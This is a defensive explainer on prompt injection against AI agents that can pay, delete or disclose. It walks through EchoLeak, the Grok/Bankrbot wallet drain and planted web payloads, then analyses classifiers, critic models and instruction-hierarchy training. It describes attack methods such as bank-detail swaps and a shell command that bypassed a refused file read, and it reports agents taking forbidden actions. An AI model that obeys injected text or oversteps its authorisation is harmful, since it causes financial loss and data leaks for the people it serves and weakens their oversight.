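# Defending AI agents with consequential permissions against prompt injection

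## What prompt injection is and why an agent's permissions matter

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads text and writes what comes next. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes the model act against the wishes of the person it works for. The name dates from 2022. A successful attack on a chatbot usually produces a bad answer, while one on an agent may result in a payment, a deleted folder or a leaked customer record.

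An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox, a database or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and gives details such as which account and how much. Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the request. The service that receives it, such as a bank's interface or a mail server, is the downstream system. Many tool calls are harmless. A consequential permission is authority to make calls whose misuse causes real loss, such as paying money, deleting or disclosing data, or changing access rights. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) call injection against an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem" in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

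### One sequence of tokens

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that a typical agent runs. The cycle starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request. The model may reason first, then writes a tool call. Software executes the call and adds the result to the same running text, which the model reads before it writes the next call. If a user asks an agent to deal with the morning's email, then within a few turns the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails that strangers sent overnight are all in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and predicts.

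A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model does not inherently distinguish between the two. It predicts the next token from the text so far, regardless of who wrote that text.

Developers label each segment of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these role markers as the intended defence. But the markers are more tokens in the same sequence. Training usually teaches a model to give them weight, though nothing in the architecture forces it to. Wang and colleagues note that text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one closely enough that the model acts on it.

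In direct injection, somebody types the instructions into the chat as the user. In indirect injection, the instructions are in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. Indirect injection is the main worry with agents because the attacker needs no account or access to the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it.

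Two more terms help in judging how exposed an agent is. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) borrows them from older security engineering. A source is a channel through which an outsider can influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous under that influence. An attacker needs both. An agent that pays invoices but reads only what its owner types in has a sink and hardly any source. If it also reads invoices from the inbox, as most people would want it to, it has both.

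Injected text can come from sources that few people would think to check. In December 2026, a developer found that ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned text addressed to his AI agent. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the text asked the agent to send back details of his computer and its own operating instructions. The company described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such material as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data. The developer had also checked the connection, and it carried a valid certificate for the provider's own domain. The certificate confirmed the source of the text, but it couldn't establish whether an agent should obey it.

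### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language software uses to query databases. In the 1990s and 2000s, many websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into an SQL query. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could change what the query did and, on a badly built site, read or alter the entire database.

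The parameterised query solved this problem. The program first gives the database a query with a blank in it. The database parses the query and fixes its structure before putting the visitor's text into the blank as a value. It then treats whatever the visitor typed as a string to look up, so the defence doesn't depend on spotting malicious input. Narisetty and colleagues trace the same history, which they sum up as "detection lost and structure won", through buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, two other attacks in which data ended up running as code.

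The fix depends on SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell where the command ends and the value begins. Natural language has no such boundary between instructions and data. The same sentence, "Please forward the attached to accounts", is an instruction when the user types it and part of the content when it appears in an email the user wants summarised.

Unlike with a database, people often want an agent to take direction from what it reads, such as by following the steps in a setup file or choosing between two actions based on what a document contains. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, and they find that many defences do well on existing tests because they suppress the material these tasks need. So even a perfect separation of instructions from data would prevent prompt injection partly by making the agent less useful.

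David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, as SQL injection does, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone. OpenAI is more hopeful about the models themselves, and expects a maximally intelligent one to resist manipulation better than a human employee would. It also reports that the most effective attacks now resemble ordinary social engineering, using a plausible business email instead of a crude override. To catch these attacks, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

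OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the refund software caps what any one customer can get. The worker's judgment corresponds to a probabilistic defence, which stops attacks only some of the time because it relies on a model's judgment. Examples include training a model to refuse injected instructions and using an input classifier, a model that flags content that looks like an injected instruction. The refund cap is a deterministic control, a rule that ordinary software enforces in the same way whatever the model has been persuaded to believe. With enough such rules, one can calculate the maximum loss, which is the most that can be lost if an attacker fully controls the agent. The residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards.

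Deterministic does not mean complete, though. A rule can cover the wrong thing, or leave a gap beside it.

### One email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could use it to extract internal data by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The email looks like routine business correspondence and sits in an employee's mailbox. When the employee later asks Copilot something about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email's text leads the model to pick out sensitive details and write them into its answer in a form that makes the employee's own software send them to an outside server when it displays the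 page, without the employee clicking anything.

The attack got past three safeguards. Microsoft had an input classifier for exactly this kind of attack, but it missed the email, which read like a request to a human colleague. A filter on outgoing links missed a variant. A browser rule that blocked connections to unknown sites still allowed connections to a Microsoft service, which relayed the request. Only the classifier was probabilistic; the link filter and the browser rule were ordinary software with flaws. Engineers can find and fix flaws of that kind, but no one can list every phrasing that a classifier will miss.

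Copilot also could not send email. Nominally, it could only read and answer. The sink was the display of the answer, which nobody would have listed as a permission.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper also reports that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers, so EchoLeak is a demonstration against a live product rather than a breach.

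In May 2026, a prompt injection attack caused an actual loss through Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, an agent that moves cryptocurrency when it receives instructions in posts there. An attacker published an encoded message, which Grok decoded and repeated in a public reply. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the owner of a wallet assigned to Grok and sent away 3 billion DRB tokens, which OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values at $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* locates the weak point in "the handoff from language to authority". Grok only wrote a sentence, but Bankrbot was set up to treat Grok's sentences as payment orders. About 80% of the money was returned, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав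 команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. Bankrbot's developers had previously made it ignore Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but they had not carried that rule over into the newest version.

### What people have planted on the open web

Several groups searched public web pages for injections in 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes in 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge intent and reviewed the results by hand. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI-written answers, and notices meant to keep AI systems away. A smaller share aimed to steal data or wipe the reader's machine, and Google thought these were crude and unlikely to work. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish a count, so the figure doesn't show how common they were.

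*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) is more useful for judging scale. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. This is a lower bound because they searched for known English phrases. Two further data sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which more than 4,000 tried to protect content or personal information and only 13 tried to extract secrets. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display. When the researchers had models summarise a sample of these pages, few models followed the planted text.

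The security company Forcepoint selected ten live examples of indirect prompt injection, some written for agents with real authority. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes one that specifies every step of a $5,000 payment, including the final confirmation, and another that tries to get a coding assistant to delete files, apparently backups. Sewani argues that the impact grows with the agent's privileges, so a page that wastes a summariser's time could empty an account if the agent reading it can make payments.

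Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint findings in April and noted that neither team had seen sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did think the wording shared between sites suggested organised tooling. That seems a weak inference, because people copy from each other, and Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all their cases, including pranks and copyright notices.

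A later attack looks more deliberate. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the summer of 2026, describes a fake software documentation site that tells agents to buy a $3 licence key. Ten code repositories lead to similar sites. In a sandbox, 4 of the 26 models Zscaler tested made the payment. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in amounts larger than the site's price, so there is no sign yet that a real agent paid. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a Zscaler researcher says the sums may be kept small to stay within the spending limits people give their agents.

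All of these searches count text left in public for any agent to find. They would miss an email written for one company's assistant, as in EchoLeak, or a page that shows its injection only to AI visitors. The low numbers therefore offer some reassurance about an agent that browses at random, but much less about one that a particular attacker has reason to target.

Anyone deciding what such an agent may do faces three questions. When is a safeguard that sometimes fails reliable enough to let the agent make payments, delete data or disclose information? How should the systems the agent acts on be built to limit the harm from a mistaken or malicious action? And what should a vendor who calls an agent safe have to disclose about the remaining risk?

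## Listing what the agent can read and do, and ranking its actions by harm

The answers to those questions depend on the particular agent, so the first job is to write an inventory of it:

1. List every source that an outsider can write to, directly or through somebody else.
2. List every tool the agent has and the credential behind it, meaning the password, key or token that gives the tool its authority. Note everything the credential permits, including things the agent has no reason to do.
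3. Trace every path from a source to a sink, including paths that run through a stored record, another program or a later session.
4. Rank each action by how much its misuse could cost, whether anyone can reverse it, who bears the loss and how fast the agent can repeat it.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) sorts an agent's tools into those that retrieve trusted data, those that retrieve untrusted data, and those that take actions. In an email client, the user's drafts are trusted, but messages and attachments are untrusted because they may come from anyone.

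This sorting is only a start, because a tool for reading can also leak data. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see which actions various approval policies would have paused. They could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A policy of pausing every write would have paused 18 of those actions. The other 11 depended on web page fetches, which can leak data because the agent sends the page's address to whoever runs the site. A policy that also treated such fetches as possible leaks would have paused all 29, with only nine extra pauses across 1,209 ordinary runs.

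### An accounts-payable assistant

From here on, the example is an assistant in the accounts-payable department of an invented company. It reads supplier emails, matches invoices to purchase orders, edits supplier records and pays invoices. Companies are already building such systems. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), for example, lists separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them and executing payments.

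The mailbox is the assistant's obvious source of text from outsiders, since anyone can write to it. Supplier records also contain such text, though they look internal, because suppliers provided the names, addresses and notes in them, often by email. Purchase orders can contain it too if a buyer has pasted in a line from a quotation.

Tracing the paths shows that the assistant can email text to anyone, even though it has no email tool and nobody meant to grant this ability. When it pays an invoice, the accounting system emails a remittance advice, a short notice of the payment, to the supplier's address on file. The assistant writes the reference line in that notice and can edit the address.

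### Ranking the actions

The ranking should account for speed, because an agent can repeat one mistake for every supplier within minutes, while a clerk who falls for the same trick will probably make one wrong change. It should also account for who bears the loss, since the company that grants a permission may be risking other people's data or money.

Reversibility needs the most care. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes:

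| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Let the agent act |
| R1, restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or set a budget in advance |
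| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or anything else that nobody can recall or make good | Never act alone |

An action doesn't belong in R1 just because it has an undo command. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then made a legitimate change to it. Restoring the saved copy erased the later change in all eight trials. Choosing a class also takes judgment. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the pair's draft labels with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Whoever fills in the table should therefore record the reason for each class.

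For the accounts-payable assistant, the ranking might look like this:

| Rank | Action | Worst plausible loss | Reversibility | Who bears it | How fast it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit a supplier's bank details | Every payment to that supplier until someone notices | R1 until the next payment, then R3 | Usually the company, which still owes the supplier | Every supplier within minutes |
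| 2 | Pay an invoice | The amount paid, up to whatever the bank will allow | R3 | The company | As fast as the bank accepts payments |
| 3 | Write text into a remittance advice | Other suppliers' prices and bank details leak | R4 | Those suppliers and the company | Once per payment |
| 4 | Edit a supplier's contact details | Queries and payment notices go to a stranger, which hides other fraud | R1 until a message goes out, then R4 | The supplier and the company | Every supplier within minutes |
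| 5 | Match an invoice to an order and clear it | A false or inflated invoice goes forward for payment | R1 until payment, then R3 | The company | Every open invoice within minutes |
| 6 | Overwrite or blank supplier records | Payments stop while staff rebuild the records | R1 with a full backup and no later edits, otherwise R3 | The company, and suppliers it pays late | Every record within minutes |
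| 7 | Read supplier emails and attachments | None directly, but outsiders' text gets in | R0, or R4 if the mail reader loads remote images | Whoever the leaked data concerns | Continuously |
| 8 | Read orders and supplier records | None directly, but it supplies the data for a leak | R0 | Nobody directly | Continuously |

The leak ranks third, even though it is harder to reverse than a wrong payment, because this company's supplier prices are worth less than its bank balance. A hospital's billing office might well rank a leak first.

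Matching invoices belongs in the ranking because it is a fraud check as well as a clerical task. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a test in which a planted reference note encourages an invoice checker to dismiss genuine mismatches in bank account numbers. The checker moves no money, but if it follows the note, fraudulent invoices get past it.

### Why bank details come first

Changing a supplier's account number moves no money and looks like routine data entry, but by Waghmare and Sufi's conditions it is restorable only until an outsider acts on it, which happens with the next payment to the supplier. Anyone who spots the error before then can type the old number back in, but after the payment, doing so corrects the record without recovering the money.

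Suppose a supplier bills $40,000 a month. A thief who changes the supplier's bank details can wait for a genuine invoice, which will match a genuine order for the right amount, whereas a thief who sends a false invoice has to get an unfamiliar bill past the matching step. Only the account number is wrong, and if the payment software checks it at all, it probably checks it against the record the thief altered. If the supplier first asks about the missing money six weeks after the first missed payment, the company will already have sent the thief $80,000.

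The same fraud already works on people. CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds* describes how a fraudster tricked the city's accounts-payable staff into changing a vendor's bank details. The scheme diverted $1.52 million, of which the city recovered $721,236. The fraud began with a fake supplier contact form, which is a good reason not to rank changes to contact details as the least harmful actions.

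Business email compromise covers frauds in which criminals pose as a trusted business contact. According to Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, the FBI received 24,768 complaints of it in 2025, with losses totaling $3.046 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. *A2AS* (2025) describes an equivalent attack on an AI assistant, in which hidden text in an invoice leads the assistant to replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's.

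A single edit, then, should take its rank from what it leads to. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, make this precise for a sequence of tool calls. They score each step between 0 and 1 for how well a later action could reverse it, and give the whole sequence the score of its worst step:

score(sequence) = min(score of each step)

If an edit that scores 0.95 is followed by a payment that scores 0, the sequence scores 0 overall. But the method scores only the calls the agent is about to make, and the payment might come a week later from a scheduled run. The person writing the inventory therefore has to add the link between the edit and the payment.

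Kang and colleagues also tested the score as an automatic veto, blocking any change that scored below 0.80. Average task reward, which measures how well agents did their work, rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, and stronger agents often did worse with the veto. The veto may still have been worthwhile, because reward doesn't measure prevented harm. But these results suggest using reversibility to decide where to put controls, instead of blocking every change with a low score.

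### Two quick screening rules

A full inventory takes time, but two short rules can flag a dangerous agent before the inventory is finished. Simon Willison, a developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", published the first in June 2025. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can make it collect private data and send it away, and removing any one of them blocks the theft.

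The accounts-payable assistant has all three, because the remittance advice gives it outside communication. This rule is useful for finding such indirect routes. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes one in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain external images, and opening such an email could send data to an attacker's server.

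Suppose the company standardizes the wording of the remittance advice and sends it to an address the assistant can't edit. If no other outgoing channel remains, the assistant passes Willison's test. But it will still pay a thief, because the thief provides the account number and needs no private data, and it can still wipe the supplier records. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives a simpler case in which files are destroyed but no data is leaked. Hidden text in an email tells an agent to delete the user's files. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, accepts that the trifecta covers only data theft.

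Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, broadens the test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, the text available to the model. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must supervise it.

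The assistant has all three, and fixing the remittance advice doesn't change that. Giving up B would leave it nothing useful to do. It could give up A by reading mail only from trusted senders, as Meta suggests for an inbox assistant, but a thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox could still send it mail from a trusted address. Giving up C is more practical. The assistant would still read, match and prepare the edits and payments, but a person or another system would approve them.

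The company could instead split the work between two sessions, which appears to satisfy the rule, and still lose money. One session reads the emails and passes a supplier name, an amount and an account number to a second session, which makes the payment. The second session never sees a sentence an outsider wrote, so a thief has little room to inject instructions into it, but it still pays the account number the thief provided. The company can find this flaw by tracing the account number from the email to the payment, but not by counting properties.

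Willison later also objected that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the combination of A and C as safe. In the Grok theft, Grok by itself had only A and C, since it read strangers' posts and published replies, but its replies reached Bankrbot, which could make payments. Anyone applying the rule has to count the properties of all connected systems together.

Meta also says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. Zhao and Lin (2026) measured such mistakes in *DEPUTYBENCH* by giving 12 current models work in simulated companies. In one task, a supervisor asks for approval of a payment of 86,400, but a notice in the files has lowered the limit from 100,000 to 50,000. Across tasks where the records or policies ruled out an action, the models took it 12% of the time. Rates ranged from 0.9% for the two best models to 37.3% for the worst.

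The usual objection to both rules is that most useful agents fail them. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how many uses the trifecta restricts. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

The rules restrict only what an agent does unsupervised in one session, so a company can still automate much of its work. Most accounts-payable work is reading and matching, which the assistant can do alone as long as clearing an invoice doesn't release the money. Suppliers change banks far less often than they send invoices, so checking every change of bank details takes little time.

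A newer objection is that models now resist injection well enough to make the rules unnecessary. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code, its coding agent, running in a mode that screens actions automatically. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any version of that mode could stop an attack through a malicious software package. Meta wrote its rule to apply only until models resist injection reliably, so better results could in principle make it unnecessary. How reliable a model must be depends on how much harm a failure could do, and working that out still requires listing what the agent can read and do.

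### What people leave off the list

The easiest way to connect an agent is to let it use the account of the employee who set it up, but the agent then inherits every permission that person has accumulated. If the accounts-payable assistant runs under the finance director's login, it may also be able to change the payroll, even if its list of tools includes nothing for payroll. A credential limited to the agent's task avoids this. Credentials can also leak. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of passwords or keys that an agent loads while debugging and that end up in an outgoing email.

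A general-purpose shell runs whatever command the agent types, so one row in the table can't describe it. The inventory has to record that an agent with a shell can do anything that the account running the shell can do. Willison describes a demonstration against Google's coding tool Antigravity in which the file reader refused to open a protected file of secret keys, so the model printed the file with a shell command instead.

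*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, says that each added tool expands both what an agent can do and what can reach it. This also applies to skills, which are installable packages of instructions. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) treats the text of skills as a source and finds that the agents it examined did not validate that text adequately.

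The labels that come with tools don't replace a separate review of what each tool can do. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found 118 differences. For 20 tools, the developers' labels would have let an agent act without approval where the draft labels required it.

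**Memory.** Many agents keep notes between sessions. Suppose the assistant reads an email on Monday and notes that a supplier has changed banks. On Friday, in a session where it reads no email, it finds the note and treats it as the company's own knowledge. Friday's session seems to pass the Rule of Two because its only untrustworthy input arrived four days earlier. The memory store therefore belongs on the list as both a source and a sink, unless software gives each note a provenance label that records where it came from and how far to trust it.

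## How classifiers, critic models and trained resistance work, and how they fail

An inventory shows which harmful actions an attacker's text could lead to. Several layers of defence stand in the way, and most of them rely on a model's judgment. Suppose the accounts-payable assistant receives an email that appears to come from a supplier. It has a plausible invoice attached, and one paragraph asks for a new account number to replace the one on file. Depending on the product, the email may have to get past five layers:

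| Layer | What goes in | What it decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-hierarchy training, done in advance | Practice conversations with conflicting instructions | Which instruction the model should follow | A model that tends to prefer its principal's instructions |
| Spotlighting | The text of the email | Nothing, since it marks all outside text alike | Marked text and a warning |
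| Input classifier or probe | The email, or the model's internal activity while reading it | Whether the text looks like an injected instruction | A block, a warning or a closer check |
| The agent itself | The task, the email and any warnings | What to do next | A refusal or a tool call |
| Critic model | The proposed tool call and some context | Whether the call serves the user's request | Approval or a veto |

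### Training a model to rank instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. In OpenAI's current version, system messages from the model's provider rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and then tool results. An email reaches the agent as a tool result, so any instructions in it rank lowest.

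Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule exactly. Start with B, the set of all possible responses, and work down the ranking. At each role, let C be the set of responses that satisfy that role's instructions:

- If B and C overlap, B shrinks to the overlap.
- If they do not overlap, B stays as it was, and the model ignores that role's instructions.

This rule applies only when instructions conflict. If the company's only instruction is to process supplier mail, an emailed request to change an account number doesn't conflict with it, so the rule lets the request through. A developer can create a conflict by adding a standing instruction never to change bank details at an email's request.

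Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to follow the rule. Each practice task has a high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model, with its safety training removed, writes a low-ranking message meant to make the first model break that instruction, tries it on that model and revises it. A short program then checks whether the response followed the high-ranking instruction. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model can't earn its reward by refusing everything. When the researchers left those tasks out, the model's average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

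The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed set of OpenAI's own prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The perfect score is mostly a sign that OpenAI's set is now too easy for the model.

The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn fewer than five levels, each tied to a type of message. An email from the finance director and one from a stranger are both tool results, so they get the same rank. The labels also have to be right, because, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains, a trained model gives more weight to whatever carries a privileged label. If the developer's software copies notes from supplier records into the system prompt, the training leads the model to give more weight to any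 instructions in those notes, whoever wrote them.

### Marking text from outside

Spotlighting changes the email's text so that the model can tell where it came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the email.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol between all the words of the email.
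- **Encoding** rewrites the email in a code such as base64, which a capable model can still read.

In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. These were simple, fixed attacks on models from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of today's risk. The researchers also warn that an attacker who learns the delimiters can imitate them, and that encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at its tasks.

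Google later tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the method works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model. That probably makes it weaker against the supplier's email, where the request is for a routine change and needs no trigger phrase.

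### Classifiers and probes

An input classifier gives the email a suspicion score, which software compares with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more genuine mail.

A probe works on the agent's internal activity instead of the text. As a language model reads, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

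score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The agent has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. This makes it an attractive first filter that sends only suspicious text to a slower model. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs across many of its products.

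Probes can score very well in tests. The same paper cites AUROC scores of 0.93 to 0.98 for probes on agents in long conversations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But the score depends on the choice of clean examples. In standard training data, attacked examples tend to differ from clean ones in length, position or formatting, and a probe can learn those differences instead of learning to detect the attack. Probes trained on such data flagged most of the harmless examples that resembled attacks in the paper's tests.

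Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, raise the same problem for an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. Their probe scored almost perfectly, but their follow-up checks did not support treating that score as proof that it detects malicious content. The labels recorded only whether an injection was present, not whether it worked. They studied one model on one benchmark, so it is unclear how far the finding generalises.

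Most accounts payable mail is harmless but resembles prompt injection, because suppliers constantly write instructions like "please pay within 14 days" and "quote this reference". A company buying a classifier therefore needs to know the classifier's false-alarm rate on the company's own mail, which can't be determined from a high AUROC on a vendor's test set.

Products also differ in what they do with a flagged email or page. Chrome's classifier runs alongside the main model and blocks actions based on content it judges to be deliberately targeting that model. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a warning and lets the agent continue. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which the agent's next reasoning begins with a cautionary passage if a probe raises an alarm. Warnings let the agent keep using a wrongly flagged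 email, but they leave the decision to the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

### The agent's own refusal

After the email is marked and perhaps flagged, the agent decides what to do. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail at this point because safety training leads the agent to refuse.

Trained resistance may now stop more attacks than some add-on filters. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 existing injection attacks against an agent based on GPT-5.2. With no added defence, only 0.2% of the attacks succeeded. Llama Prompt Guard 2, an input classifier, flagged 34.9% of the same attacks. However, these were known attacks, and attackers who adapt to a defence usually succeed more often.

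If the agent does propose the edit, a critic can still veto it. Google and Anthropic have both published detailed designs for one.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's Chrome browser has an agent, based on the Gemini model, that can click, type and move between sites. In December 2025, Google announced a critic model for it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how it works:

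1. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action.
2. The User Alignment Critic, a separate model also built with Gemini, receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered page content.
3. The critic judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal.
4. If it approves, the browser carries out the action. If not, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries again or, after repeated failures, returns control to the user.

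A variant of the critic also checks whether a new site is relevant to the task before the agent may open it. This check is part of a wider system of limits called Agent Origin Sets.

Because the critic never receives the page, text hidden there can't influence it directly, but it also lacks context. A critic like this for the accounts-payable assistant would receive a proposed change to a supplier's account number. It might veto the change if the user had asked only for invoices to be paid. But if the user had asked the assistant to "update supplier details from today's emails", the change would serve the stated goal, and the critic would have no way to detect that the new number came from a stranger.

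In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) says the critic in Chrome's auto browse feature still analysed only metadata as of August 2026. Neither post gives an error rate for the critic, so outsiders can assess how it is designed but not how often it catches an attack.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval before running commands or changing files. Auto mode, released in March 2026, hands most of those approvals to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. A probe scans tool results for injected instructions, and a critic model, which Anthropic calls the transcript classifier, checks actions before they run. Each proposed tool call goes through up to four steps:

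1. Software lets tools that only read or search run without a check.
2. It also allows file edits inside the project folder, because developers can review those through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and external tools, goes to the classifier. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage would block the call, the second stage gives the same model the same material, asks it to reason, and makes the final decision.

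The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the full commands. Software removes tool results because injected text arrives in them. It also removes the agent's explanations, since an agent could write a persuasive case for a bad action. When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results back, the classifier got worse at catching overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the user authorised. When the classifier received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

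The classifier follows more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and disabling logs. It also has to assess whether the user consented to an action, and it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user what to do, or ends the session if no user is available.

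Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test set | Error measured | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage re-examines only calls that the first stage would block, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage let through. It also adds misses by wrongly clearing some calls. Of every 100 overreaching actions, the first stage allows about 7 and the second clears roughly 10 more.

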